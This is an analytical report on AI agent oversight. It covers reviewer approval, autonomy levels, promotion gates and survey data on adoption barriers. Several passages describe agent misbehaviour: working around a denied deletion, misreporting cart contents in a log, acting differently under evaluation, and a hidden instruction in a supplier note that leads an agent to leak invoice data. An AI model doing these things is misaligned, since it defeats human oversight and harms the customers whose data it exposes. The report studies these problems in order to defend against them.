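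Alder could check its clerks the way Anthropic checked its testers. The manager could slip a few wrong refunds into the queue each week, make sure no money leaves the shop, and count how many of them the clerks refuse. She would learn much more from that count than from the approval rate.

### What the reviewer can see

A reviewer, however careful, can judge only what the request shows. If the merge agent asks Nora, "Merge duplicate records for J. Martin?", she will probably agree, though she would probably refuse if the request also showed that the two records have different birth dates.

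Many products show users very little when asking for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* gives the example of prompts that ask "Allow this action?" without any context, and finds that the most common kind of prompt in use shows a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving a command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine but permits whatever code that file contains.

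That paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and 31 involved uninformative prompts. The two problems are related, since people have less reason to keep answering prompts they can't judge.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much it helps to give reviewers better information. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups and gave each volunteer 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The last column of the table applies each group's median review time to the 2,000 daily actions in the earlier calculation. These totals probably understate the work, because a few long reviews can raise the average well above the median.

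| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Time for 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 9 hours |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 13 hours |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 21 hours |
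| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 18 hours |

Bad approvals fell from 55.0% to 32.5% when the volunteers could also see the exact details, the user's instructions and the log, though they became slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests. The benefit of arranging the facts is less certain. After adjustment, volunteers who saw the arranged facts approved 7.9 percentage points fewer bad requests than the group with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

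One of their examples shows why the history matters. A user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse. A filter that checks each action separately for risk could also miss the problem.

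A company can show the reviewer where the file came from only if it has a record of the agent's earlier steps. In the Strata survey, only 45% had end-to-end session tracing. A company that uses approval because it can't trace its agents may therefore give its reviewers little more than a short description, the condition in which the volunteers did worst. This is a stronger objection to using approval in place of visibility than the time reviewers spend on it.

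The agent's own account can't fill the gap. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that lets them edit its plan, approve irreversible actions and take over the browser. One participant who used it to order food read in its log that it had added three items to the cart and believed this, but the cart contained two.

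The researchers later designed a clearer display and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In the research before that display, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

The analyst firm HFS Research and the IT-services company Altimetrik surveyed 505 senior executives at large companies for *Humans at the Helm of AI*, a report with 2026 data. The report states that 53% name human-in-the-loop as their main governance mechanism, while only 18% can question the reasoning behind what they approve.

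Both descriptions go beyond the survey questions, which covered AI in general. The 53% chose human-in-the-loop as one of their top three ways of building trust in AI. The 18% said leaders and teams had clear visibility into how AI reaches decisions, and another 26% received explanations but relied heavily on experts to interpret them. Nora could do her job without knowing why the model picked record 4471, as long as she could see the birth dates.

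More worryingly, only 26% of the survey's respondents said human judgment prevails when it differs from an AI recommendation, while 15% said the AI's recommendation often carries more weight or decides the matter by default. The rest used joint reviews or said it depends. Even a well-informed clerk offers little protection if her manager expects her to defer to the agent.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for alternatives after a user denies permission. If Nora refuses to let the merge agent delete a record, it might try to blank out the customer's details instead. An unsanctioned agent with a working database key would never ask her at all. The shop can cover both cases by having the database hold every deletion or overwrite of a customer record until a clerk approves it, whichever program sends the request.

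## Levels of autonomy and the conditions for raising them

Having a clerk approve every deletion protects the shop's customers but slows the merge agent down, so the shop will eventually want to let the agent delete some records without her approval. Several organisations have published models for this decision that divide autonomy into levels or steps, and most include what a company needs before an agent moves up. The models are recommendations, and there is very little data on how well agents perform under them.

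The surveys mostly recorded how far companies had got with deployment rather than how much autonomy their agents had. In the Strata survey, 40% of organisations had agents in production, 31% were running pilots or tests and 19% were still planning. A refund agent in production has almost no autonomy if a clerk approves every refund, while an agent in a pilot may be changing live records on its own.

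### An agent's autonomy and a company's maturity

In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Jim Reavis (2026), CSA's co-founder and chief executive, distinguishes an agent's autonomy from an organisation's maturity. Autonomy is what a single system may do without a person, while maturity is whether the company has the policies, processes, skills and tools to manage AI securely. The online shop might have one agent that only summarises reviews and another that pays refunds on its own, but the same people and tools look after both.

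Other publications apply the word "maturity" to the agent. The consulting firm Accenture, in its *Agent Gallery* documentation, defines an agent's maturity as how much autonomy and agency it has, and certifies its security separately. The Agentic Trust Framework, described below, also calls its scale of autonomy a maturity model. This wording makes the top level sound like the goal, although the agent that summarises reviews can rightly stay at the lowest level for years because nobody needs it to do more.

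### Reavis's six levels

Reavis based his scale on the car industry's levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5. The examples in the table are from the online shop.

| Level | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Give information, while people carry out every action | It lists possible duplicate records |
| 1: assisted | Carry out each action after a person approves it | It merges two records once Nora agrees |
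| 2: supervised | Carry out a plan or batch that a person has approved | It merges 60 pairs from an approved list |
| 3: conditional | Act alone within set boundaries and refer other cases to a person | It pays refunds up to $50 and passes on larger ones |
| 4: high autonomy | Act alone across a broad area while people watch for anomalies | It handles all refunds and replacements |
| 5: full autonomy | Set its own goals and perhaps change its own behaviour | It decides to start a loyalty scheme |

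Reavis considers Level 5 unsuitable for companies today and includes it only to mark the end of the scale.

The biggest change is from Level 2 to Level 3, when people stop approving the agent's work and write boundaries for it instead. Reavis says a company then needs boundaries that software can read, a mechanism that prevents violations, a way to refer cases to a person, and a log of the agent's decisions. He insists on prevention because a policy that forbids an agent to use live systems is meaningless if the agent's account can still reach them. For Level 4 he adds continuous monitoring, a fast kill switch, and a senior executive who formally accepts the risk.

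He also estimates that most organisations with agents do not formally classify the agents' autonomy or use technical controls to enforce its limits. He bases this on conversations and various industry surveys, so it is largely an impression.

An agent's risk depends on what it acts on as well as its level. Level 3 over ticket labels is much safer than Level 3 over payments, and Reavis asks whether any AI should have Level 4 autonomy over financial transactions. He leaves open whether an agent should have a single level. The refund agent example suggests that it shouldn't. The shop might let the agent pay small refunds on its own but require a clerk's approval before it changes a customer's address, so a single level would misdescribe some of its work. Giving each kind of action its own level is more accurate but creates a longer list to maintain.

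### The Agentic Trust Framework

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), published five days after Reavis's article, specifies how long and how well an agent should perform before it moves up, which his article doesn't. Its author, Josh Woodruff, runs MassiveScale.AI, which offers companies training, certification and help implementing the framework. The specification is free, but companies that find its requirements for moving up difficult to meet are potential customers for MassiveScale.AI.

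The framework names its four levels after jobs:

- An Intern reads data and reports on it, but can't change anything.
- A Junior proposes actions and carries them out only after a person approves.
- A Senior carries out approved types of action alone, within limits, and tells people afterwards.
- A Principal works alone within an approved domain and refers only unusual cases to people.

Intern and Junior correspond to Reavis's Levels 0 and 1. A Senior is roughly at Level 3, and a Principal is between Levels 3 and 4. The framework has no separate level for an agent that carries out an approved plan.

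An agent must pass five gates to be promoted: performance, security, business value, incidents and sign-off. The table splits the performance gate into its three measures.

| Gate | Intern to Junior | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: minimum time at the current level | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Performance: accuracy | No threshold | Above 95% | Above 99% |
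| Performance: availability | Above 99% | Above 99.5% | Above 99.9% |
| Security validation | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | Also a penetration test | Also adversarial testing |
| Business value | Success metrics, a baseline and stakeholder sign-off | Also a calculation of return on investment | Same as for Senior |
| Incident record | No critical incidents | Also causes analysed and fixes verified for other incidents | Same as for Senior |
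| Governance sign-off | Technical and business owners | Also the security team | Also the risk committee |

Some of these conditions have little to do with trust. A requirement of 99.9% availability over eight weeks allows about 80 minutes of downtime, so a refund agent that was offline for two hours would not be promoted even if it had never issued a wrong refund.

Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal. Woodruff (2026), in *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, presents automatic demotion as a general rule of the framework and says a company can revoke autonomy in seconds. Neither article defines "significant" or specifies how many levels the agent drops. The rule is sensible, but it gives a team that depends on its agent a reason to call an incident minor. The shop could reduce this temptation by having someone outside the support team classify incidents.

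### The 14-week minimum

The waiting periods add up to

$$2 + 4 + 8 = 14 \text{ weeks}$$

from an agent's first deployment to its promotion to Principal. This is the nearest thing to a numerical time-to-trust in CSA's publications, although the framework doesn't use the phrase. (The shop's 14 weeks in the earlier example of Gartner's definition were invented, and the match is a coincidence.)

The framework's minimum time would often be shorter under Gartner's definition, which counts only the fall in approvals. A Junior agent needs approval for every action, while a Senior agent needs none for already approved types of action. If those types cover most of the agent's work, the share of actions needing approval drops sharply after 6 weeks. The remaining 8 weeks affect how broadly the agent may act and how closely people monitor it.

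The article that introduced the framework doesn't explain why the periods are 2, 4 and 8 weeks. These periods may be reasonable, but an agent that handles 500 refunds a week would wait as long as one that handles five, despite producing far more evidence in that time.

The framework also allows 2 to 3 weeks to build a basic set of controls, which supports Interns and Juniors, and 8 to 12 weeks to build the full set, which supports Principals. A company that starts on the full set when it deploys its first Intern could therefore finish within the 14 weeks. The recommended order starts with identity in week 1 and reaches the kill switch in week 5. That delay is tolerable for an Intern, which can't change anything. A company whose agents can already write to its systems should probably build the kill switch first.

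### What a 95% acceptance rate measures

For promotion to Senior, the gate asks for accuracy above 95%, but the description of the Junior level asks for a "recommendation acceptance rate" above 95%. These are different quantities, because people can accept a wrong recommendation. If the agent gets a share $e$ of its recommendations wrong, and reviewers approve a share $g$ of the good ones and $b$ of the bad ones, the acceptance rate is

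$$A = (1-e)g + eb$$

Anthropic's testers refused about 14% of dangerous commands, so take $b = 0.86$, and assume that reviewers approve every good recommendation. Alder's agent, which gets 10% of refunds wrong, would then have an acceptance rate of 98.6% and pass easily. An agent that got a third of its recommendations wrong would still pass, at 95.3%. Customers would probably complain long before the four weeks were over, but the acceptance rate wouldn't reveal the problem.

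Cautious reviewers cause the opposite error by rejecting legitimate requests. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw only a short description approved 91.7% of legitimate requests. With reviewers like these, even an agent that made only legitimate requests would miss the acceptance rate required for more autonomy. The acceptance rate therefore depends on the shop's clerks as well as its agent.

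A better test would have someone check a random sample of the agent's recommendations against the orders and bank records. The shop would need 59 checks without an error to be 95% confident that the agent's accuracy is above 95%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is above 99%. The larger sample matters for promotion to Principal. Nobody approves a Senior agent's actions beforehand, so the shop can measure its accuracy only by checking them afterwards.

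### What eight weeks without an incident prove

A Senior that takes 500 actions a week takes 4,000 in eight weeks. Zero critical incidents in 4,000 actions sounds reassuring, but an agent with a fairly high incident rate could get there by luck. If each action causes an incident with probability $p$, independently of the others, the highest rate that is still compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence is given by

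$$(1-p)^{4000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{4000}$$

At 26,000 actions a year, that is about 20 critical incidents. This is an upper bound rather than a forecast, since an agent that bad would pass only 5% of the time. But an agent that causes five critical incidents a year would pass 46% of the time. To rule out more than one a year with the same 95% confidence, the shop would need three years without a critical incident.

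The calculation also assumes that the future resembles the test period. A refund agent that spends February and March as a Senior has never handled the returns that follow Christmas. Attackers are a bigger problem because someone who has found a way to trick the agent may wait until it can pay larger sums. The framework requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal, although it lists customer refunds as a typical job for a Senior. It would be safer to require the test before an agent first handles money alone.

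Even that test has limits. Woodruff cites forthcoming research, presented by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that is said to prove that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Woodruff concludes that companies should design for recovery, and says three of the framework's five elements deal with what happens after prevention fails.

The incident gate also counts only the incidents someone noticed. A company with poor monitoring will find it easier to pass, which is the opposite of the intended effect. The framework does require logs and anomaly detection, so a company that follows all of it has some protection against this.

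The gates are still useful, because a bad agent will often fail them and four weeks of approvals should expose its most common mistakes. But the gates are poor at ruling out rare, expensive failures, which the shop can handle better with limits, such as a daily cap on refunds. The framework includes such limits, on single transactions and on cumulative harm, and they probably matter more to the shop's safety than the eight weeks do.

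### When the model or a tool changes

An agent's good record reflects the model and tools it had at the time. If the shop replaces the language model, the refund agent may keep its name, account and autonomy level but interpret tickets differently. A new tool can matter just as much. An agent's record of safely hiding 4,000 duplicate records is little evidence of how it would use permission to delete them.

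The framework's introductory article has no rule for such changes. The strictest rule would send the agent back to Intern after each one. But reaching Principal takes at least 14 weeks, so a company that switched models every 13 weeks would never have a Principal agent. Ignoring the change would be worse, because the company would be relying on evidence about a system it no longer runs.

A practical compromise is to test the new version on several hundred old tickets in a sandbox, compare its decisions with the correct ones, and require approval for its first weeks of live work. Old tickets can't fully replace live work, since a real customer might answer the new agent's questions differently. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend evaluating agents under changed models, tools and access, and keeping earlier versions so a company can return to one that worked.

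The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently while someone is evaluating them. A probation period is an evaluation, so if the agent can tell from its instructions that a clerk will review its work, its behaviour as a Junior may be a poor guide to its behaviour as a Senior. The shop can reduce the difference by keeping the instructions the same at both levels and continuing random checks after promotion.

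### How AWS, OWASP and governments set the conditions

Three other sets of recommendations put more weight on the company's controls or the risk of the task than on the agent's record.

| Recommendations | What they grade | What should be in place before an agent acts without approval | When to reduce autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | The agent's access and autonomy | Defined boundaries, an identity for the agent, full logs, real-time monitoring and automatic kill switches | After a security event or unusual behaviour |
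| OWASP | The type of agent and the company's governance | Governance that matches the type of agent | When governance falls short |
| Six national agencies | The risk of the task | A low-risk task, minimal access, monitoring and tested plans for incidents | After failures |

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published in November 2025, separates autonomy from agency, the range of actions an agent can take. It illustrates its four "scopes" with an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1, the agent only finds free times. In Scope 2, it sends an invitation once the user approves. In Scope 3, it books the meeting on request without asking again. In Scope 4, it reads in a video call summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the meeting without being asked.

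The Agentic Trust Framework matches each of its levels to one of these scopes, but the match is only approximate. Scopes 3 and 4 differ mainly in who starts the work. The framework lists reordering stock as a job for a Senior agent, a level it places in Scope 3. If low stock triggers the order automatically, AWS's definitions would put the agent in Scope 4, which has a longer list of controls. Scope 4 can also include agents that improve themselves, which goes well beyond anything the framework allows a Principal agent to do.

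Agency and autonomy also increase together across AWS's scopes, even though AWS says an agent can have much of one and little of the other. For example, the shop's sandboxed website tester doesn't clearly fit any scope in the matrix.

AWS recommends starting in Scope 1 or 2 and moving up as the organisation's confidence and security capabilities mature, but it doesn't specify how many weeks to wait or what error rate to reach. At the highest level of autonomy, it expects people to approve fewer actions but do more auditing and validation and run more complex controls. A company that raises autonomy only to save reviewers' time may therefore save less than it expects. In another post, AWS says companies can get value from an agent responsibly only if limits are enforced outside the agent, and it uses the matrix to decide how strict those limits should be.

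The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, included an Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model in its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), the model places each deployment on a scale from AT0, for AI tools that staff use without approval, to AT5, for agents the company built itself. The levels in between cover assistants built into a vendor's product, agents on AI platforms, agents that staff build without code, and agents that write and run code.

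A second scale rates governance from 0 to 3. At Level 0 the company doesn't recognise that agents pose special risks. At Level 1 it runs pilots without defined limits. Level 2 requires formal policies, a named owner and human approval for high-impact decisions, with periodic monitoring. At Level 3 the company monitors agents continuously, can pause their autonomy with kill switches, and enforces its policies through software. A coloured grid shows which combinations of levels on the two scales are acceptable. If governance falls short, the company can add controls designed for agents, or it can cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until existing controls are enough, which the shop could do the same afternoon.

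The AT scale doesn't measure autonomy. An agent the shop built itself might only read reviews, while a coding agent one step lower might run commands without asking for approval. The categories also overlap, since a coding agent that a programmer installed without permission fits both AT0 and AT4. A company that uses the grid would still have to record separately what each agent may do on its own.

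Saleme, in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, objects that the model leaves out who validated a company's claimed level. The objection is fair, because many survey respondents who were confident in their visibility had still found unknown agents. A company could partly answer it by having an outsider pick an agent at random and ask for its owner's name, its permissions and a full record of its actions from the previous day.

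A company needs conditions on both its governance and its agents' results. If Alder checked only governance, it might let its inaccurate agent act alone because the logs are complete. Birch might give its poorly logged agent more autonomy on very little evidence if it looked only at results.

**Governments.** The agencies' joint guidance, which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April, is the most cautious of the three. It recommends increasing access and autonomy in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's scope and when to roll it back. Governance, clear accountability, monitoring and human oversight are "essential prerequisites". An appendix lists what a company should have before it deploys any agent, including strong authentication, regularly tested incident plans, and components that the owner fully understands.

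The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a limit the Agentic Trust Framework does not set. Read strictly, this rules out the refund agent, however well it performs, because it handles money and customer data. But the same guidance recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never involved in them. The most plausible reading is that an agent may prepare a high-stakes action but a person has to authorise it, which would keep the refund agent at Junior.

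The ceiling probably reflects the agencies' low opinion of current tests. They write that gaps in evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible". If so, passing a security gate is weak evidence that an agent is secure, and it is safer to limit the damage the agent can do. But many of the tasks companies most want to automate involve money or private data, so following the advice strictly means giving up most of the savings from automating them. A company that ignores the advice has to decide for itself how much risk to accept.

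The agencies and the framework also differ on who may change an agent's limits. In the framework, a Principal can negotiate its boundaries within the company's policy and request temporary privileges. The agencies would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges and want designers or operators to decide when an action needs approval. The two positions are compatible if the agent can only request changes and a separate system or a person decides.

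Australia has since repeated the advice. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the Cyber Security Centre's parent agency, recommended clear approval points for higher-risk activities. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* adds that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature. In August, after an incident it linked to agents pursuing goals in unintended ways, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also told individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and review their actions.

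### Evidence of use

The framework's introductory article describes one case, in which an unnamed healthcare IT team had a near miss caused by an automated workflow with too many privileges. The team then deployed an AI agent as an Intern, with read-only access, for two weeks. Next it made the agent a Junior, which could propose fixes but needed approval for each one. Over four weeks, the team measured recommendation quality, review effort and the incident rate. People approved more than 95% of the recommendations without changes.

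The story ends there, before the agent took any action without approval. It shows that a team could follow the first two steps and was satisfied with them, but it provides no evidence that promotion to Senior is safe. The article reports faster work without giving a figure. It also doesn't say how many recommendations the 95% is based on or whether the approved ones were right. With 40 recommendations, for example, 39 approvals would be enough.

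Woodruff's later article reports more interest from software developers. Within 30 days of publication, an architect at Microsoft had built a toolkit covering all five elements of the framework. In an 11-day test, 11 agents running at the same time generated over 7,000 governance decisions, each in less than a millisecond. Berlin AI Labs separately claimed 12 deployed services as a reference implementation.

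The Microsoft test suggests that software can check agents' actions without slowing them down much. Woodruff doesn't report how many of the 7,000 decisions were correct, or whether any agent moved up or down a level. He takes the two projects as proof that the framework meets a real need. That is plausible, but developers can build software to a specification even if its thresholds are wrong.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a June paper labelled for open peer review, also uses the framework to put CSA's own governance model for agents into practice. This may lead more companies to try the gates.

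Companies could provide better evidence by reporting how many agents they promoted, how many of those caused an incident in the following year, and how many they demoted. If agents that barely passed the 95% threshold later caused no more incidents than those that passed easily, the threshold would be doing little to screen out risky agents. Comparing these agents with ones promoted without gates would also be informative, although companies that use gates are probably more careful in other ways.

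## The barriers companies report

The staged models assume that a company can build the controls they require. Companies asked by CSA and others about barriers cite problems ranging from old login systems to executives who want to move quickly. A barrier to monitoring doesn't always stop a company from granting autonomy. If the online shop can't add its refund agent to a registry, it may postpone the launch or launch the agent anyway.

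### Identity systems built for people

Suppose Nora logs in each morning with a password and confirms the login on her phone. The merge agent has no phone, so an administrator might switch off the second check for its account or give it a static API key. Cloud Security Alliance reports that nearly half of the organisations in the Strata survey were extending identity and access management (IAM) models designed for people to agents. This is consistent with the 44% that used or planned to use static API keys and the 43% that used or planned to use passwords. Strata Identity leaves out the word "plan" and so overstates how common these credentials already were.

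Static credentials don't delay an agent's launch, and companies probably choose them because they are quick. They cause a delay later because a static key doesn't identify the person an agent is working for, so the shop needs a better credential before it lets the merge agent delete records on its own. Static keys are also riskier if agents can leak them. According to Baron, 81% of respondents in the Aembit survey agreed that prompt manipulation could make an agent reveal credentials.

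Help Net Security names several alternatives to sharing employees' credentials with agents, including SPIFFE, a standard that gives each program its own verifiable identity, but says that companies have adopted them less widely. Strata Identity therefore goes too far in claiming that teams share credentials because no alternative exists. The work of switching is probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of technology.

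Baron reports that 17% of respondents said it takes less than a day to implement and maintain authentication for a typical agent, 23% said one to three days, 20% four to ten days and 7% more than ten. The most common answer, from 32%, was that they didn't know. At three days each, 50 agents would take one engineer 150 working days, or about seven months, and at ten days each they would take more than two years. An engineer can create a static key in minutes, which makes it tempting to use one instead.

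The real total may be lower, because a second agent on the same platform can reuse much of the work done for the first. The question also combined setting up and maintaining authentication without specifying a period, so one respondent may have counted a week of setup and another a year of maintenance.

### Ownership and definitions

Baron's report states that no single team owns agents' identity and access. When asked who was primarily responsible, 28% of respondents named security, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% a dedicated identity or IAM team. Another 9% said there was no clear owner.

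These figures show that different companies give the job to different teams, not that ownership is divided within each company. If security is in charge at one company and IT at another, the job has an owner at both, and only the 9% clearly lack one.

Other surveys suggest that the problem is more common than the 9% figure indicates. *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* reports that 43% of the Strata respondents had encountered gaps in ownership and accountability. Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks via NHI* describes a survey in which 51% of organisations lacked clear ownership or accountability for non-human identities (accounts that belong to software). A company can have a team in charge of agents' access and still have individual agents that nobody looks after. For example, the shop's security team might set the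 rules for every API key without knowing who is responsible for the merge agent.

Unclear ownership can delay autonomy even when the monitoring is good. Suppose the head of support wants to raise the refund agent's limit from $50 to $100. Security controls the agent's account, engineering maintains the agent, and finance pays for wrong refunds. If any of them can block the change but none can approve it, the limit will stay at $50 however well the agent performs. Baron also warns that unclear ownership can slow the response when an agent misbehaves. But it can speed up the launch of an agent, because there may be nobody responsible for stopping it.

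A formal strategy for managing agents' identities could settle who decides. Strata Identity reports that 23% of respondents had one across the whole organisation, while 37% relied on informal practices. Deloitte's *AI agents scaling faster* reports a similar result from a much larger survey of 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries, where 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte sells consulting rather than identity software, so its figure is a more independent check than another identity vendor's would be. "Mature" is a different standard from "formal", though, since a company could write a formal strategy and not follow it.

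Inconsistent definitions make the rules harder to apply. In the Aembit survey, 63% of respondents agreed that teams describe agents inconsistently (20% strongly and 43% somewhat). At the shop, support staff might call the merge program an agent while the engineers who maintain it call it a script. If the engineers fill in the registry, they will leave the program out. They may also ignore a rule that agents need approval for deletions, because they don't think it applies.

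This may help explain why only 22% of the Aembit respondents applied their access rules to agents "very consistently", although Baron doesn't report whether the companies with inconsistent definitions were the ones that applied their rules inconsistently. Inconsistent definitions should be one of the easier barriers to remove. The shop could define an agent as any program in which a language model can trigger a change, which would settle most arguments about scripts and assistants.

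### Expertise and standards

Help Net Security lists eight top concerns that companies reported in the Strata survey, and Strata Identity gives percentages for five. Those five are listed in descending order of percentage, so the other three probably follow the same order. The table marks the ranges inferred from that order as estimates.

| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Exposure of sensitive data | 55% |
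| Unauthorised or unintended actions | 52% |
| Limited expertise | 45–52% (estimate) |
| Misuse of credentials or excessive permissions | 45% |
| Lack of standards for agents' identities | 45% |
| Difficulty discovering or registering agents | 40% |
| Integration with older systems | 40% or less (estimate) |
| Insufficient awareness or training | 40% or less (estimate) |

Help Net Security's list ranks limited expertise third, but Strata Identity leaves it out of its "top concerns". Strata sells identity software, so it has little reason to advertise a problem that customers might solve by hiring or training people.

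The list mixes harms that companies fear with obstacles to preventing them. Fear of a data leak is a reason to withhold autonomy, but it doesn't stop a company from building a log the way limited expertise does. The shop may have only one engineer who knows how to issue a token that names both Nora and the agent, and if she is busy with the website, the log will be delayed. Buying a product helps only partly, since someone still has to connect it to the database and decide what the agent may do.

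The lack of standards can give companies a reason to wait. If the shop builds its own way of recording who delegated a task, it may have to rebuild it when its helpdesk supplier adopts a different format. But while the shop waits, its agents keep working without those records. It can reduce the risk of having to rebuild by starting with records it will need under any standard, such as the agent's name, the person it acted for and the approval.

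*Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* also lists problems that respondents had already encountered. After ownership gaps, these were an inability to discover or register agents in real time (40%), inconsistent policies across environments (39%), no visibility into agents' activity (39%), excessive access (38%), trouble managing agents over their lifetime (37%) and missing links to identity providers (36%). Only seven points separate ownership gaps from the last item, too little to rank the problems confidently with 285 respondents. The article also counts a preference for human approval of access to sensitive data, held by 69%, as a "challenge encountered", so its labels warrant some caution.

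Free-text answers may show what worries people better than a list of options, which suggests answers. When Aembit respondents described their main concern about agents' access in their own words, 24% mentioned excessive permissions and 19% mentioned a lack of visibility into what agents do. However, the questionnaire was about identity and access, so even these answers were partly prompted.

### Budgets

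The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 40% of respondents to the Strata survey were increasing their overall identity and security budgets because of agents, 34% had a dedicated budget line, and 22% were moving money from other security work, while 26% planned no change. These figures add up to 122%, so some respondents must have chosen more than one answer.

CSA's publications don't compare spending with autonomy, so they don't show whether companies that spend more are closer to granting it. Higher spending could even accompany less autonomy for a while, because a company that raises its budget after discovering forty unknown agents or suffering a leak has good reason to require more approvals. The 22% who move money from other security work may not be spending more overall.

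The number of agents is growing too. In the Strata survey, 31% expected to have between 101 and 500 agents within a year. If a company's budget for overseeing agents rises by 50% while its agents triple in number, the budget per agent falls by half:

$$\frac{1.5}{3} = 0.5$$

Some costs, such as a registry licence, don't grow with each agent, so the company may still be better off. The cost of reviewing agents' work does grow, because a person can check only so many refunds a day.

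How the shop spends the money matters at least as much as the amount. Suppose it can afford either software that finds unregistered agents or a part-time clerk who checks a random sample of refunds. The software improves visibility across the company but doesn't show whether the refund agent pays the right customers. The clerk's checks could justify raising the agent's refund limit within months. The shop would be right to choose the software first if it suspects that an unknown agent can reach customer data, but that wouldn't bring the refund agent any closer to acting alone.

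### Pressure to launch quickly

Executives also face pressure to launch before any of this work is finished. In January and February 2026, Atomik Research polled 500 leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. The consulting firm EY (2026) reported that 85% of them said their organisation puts speed to market first and manages regulatory and ethical risks as the technology evolves. The other 15% said theirs puts "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment" first.

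The wording makes the second choice unattractive. Hardly any company vets a product exhaustively, so one that tests its agents for two months before launch might reasonably be among the 85%. The result shows that these companies prefer speed, but not that they skip monitoring. A more informative result is that 78% said AI adoption was outpacing their ability to manage the risks.

According to the same leaders, 52% of AI initiatives at department level lacked formal approval or oversight. This delays monitoring, because a security team can't register an agent it hasn't been told about. Yet 70% of the companies reported managing approvals and guardrails centrally, so many departments probably bypass the approval process, perhaps because it is slow. If so, adding more checks could leave more projects unreported.

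EY polled technology executives about AI in general and defined "autonomous AI" as a system that can do any intellectual task at or above human level. An initiative counted in the 52% could be a marketing team's use of a chatbot. The poll is therefore better evidence of the executives' mood than of how they treat agents.

Investors and finance directors may be equally impatient. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey by Osterman Research of 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes. The survey found that 86.3% of their organisations wanted a return on AI investments within 12 months, up from 81.9% a year earlier. Under the Agentic Trust Framework, an agent needs at least 14 weeks to reach the top level, which is more than a quarter of those 12 months.

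Pressure matters less if someone can resist it. In EY's poll, half of the leaders said that the people in charge of AI governance or ethics could halt an important project on their own authority, while 42% said these people needed the board or chief executive to intervene or approve. SecureWorld reports that in the EMA survey, chief information or technology officers approved agent deployments at 54.5% of organisations and security chiefs at 15.8%. It concludes that security leaders are largely absent from the decision. But a security chief who doesn't sign the approval may still influence the project by reviewing it.

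### Which barriers have stopped projects

Survey questions about delayed or cancelled projects are more informative than questions about worries, because a reported worry may never have changed a decision. However, the wording of questions about delays and cancellations varies a lot.

Apono, an access management vendor, reports the broadest figure, with 98% of respondents saying that security and data concerns had affected their agent projects. The respondents were 250 senior security professionals, surveyed in December 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK. An extra review step was enough for a project to count towards the 98%, and any careful company would add one. Apono describes security chiefs as "pressing the brakes", but 77% of respondents reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny, so at most 21% reported anything more serious.

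In AvePoint's survey, nearly nine in ten organisations had postponed agent deployments, by almost six months on average, mainly because of unresolved problems with data security and data management. AvePoint sells data governance software, and its respondents came only from healthcare, finance and the public sector. Organisations in these sectors hold a lot of private data and face strict rules, so others, such as online shops, might have shorter delays.

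EMA has the best evidence that barriers stop projects completely. About 30% of agent pilots had ended or stopped indefinitely (Cequence Security gives 31%), and Infosecurity Magazine reports that security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of the stalls. Taken literally, this means that security helped to end about 15% of all pilots:

$$0.30 \times 0.485 \approx 0.15$$

The 48.5% may be a share of respondents rather than of stalled pilots. It equals 98 of the 202 people surveyed, and the 22.3% that SecureWorld reports for gaps in identity and access management equals 45 of them. If these are shares of respondents, EMA's survey shows how many people blame security for stalled pilots but not how many pilots stalled because of security.

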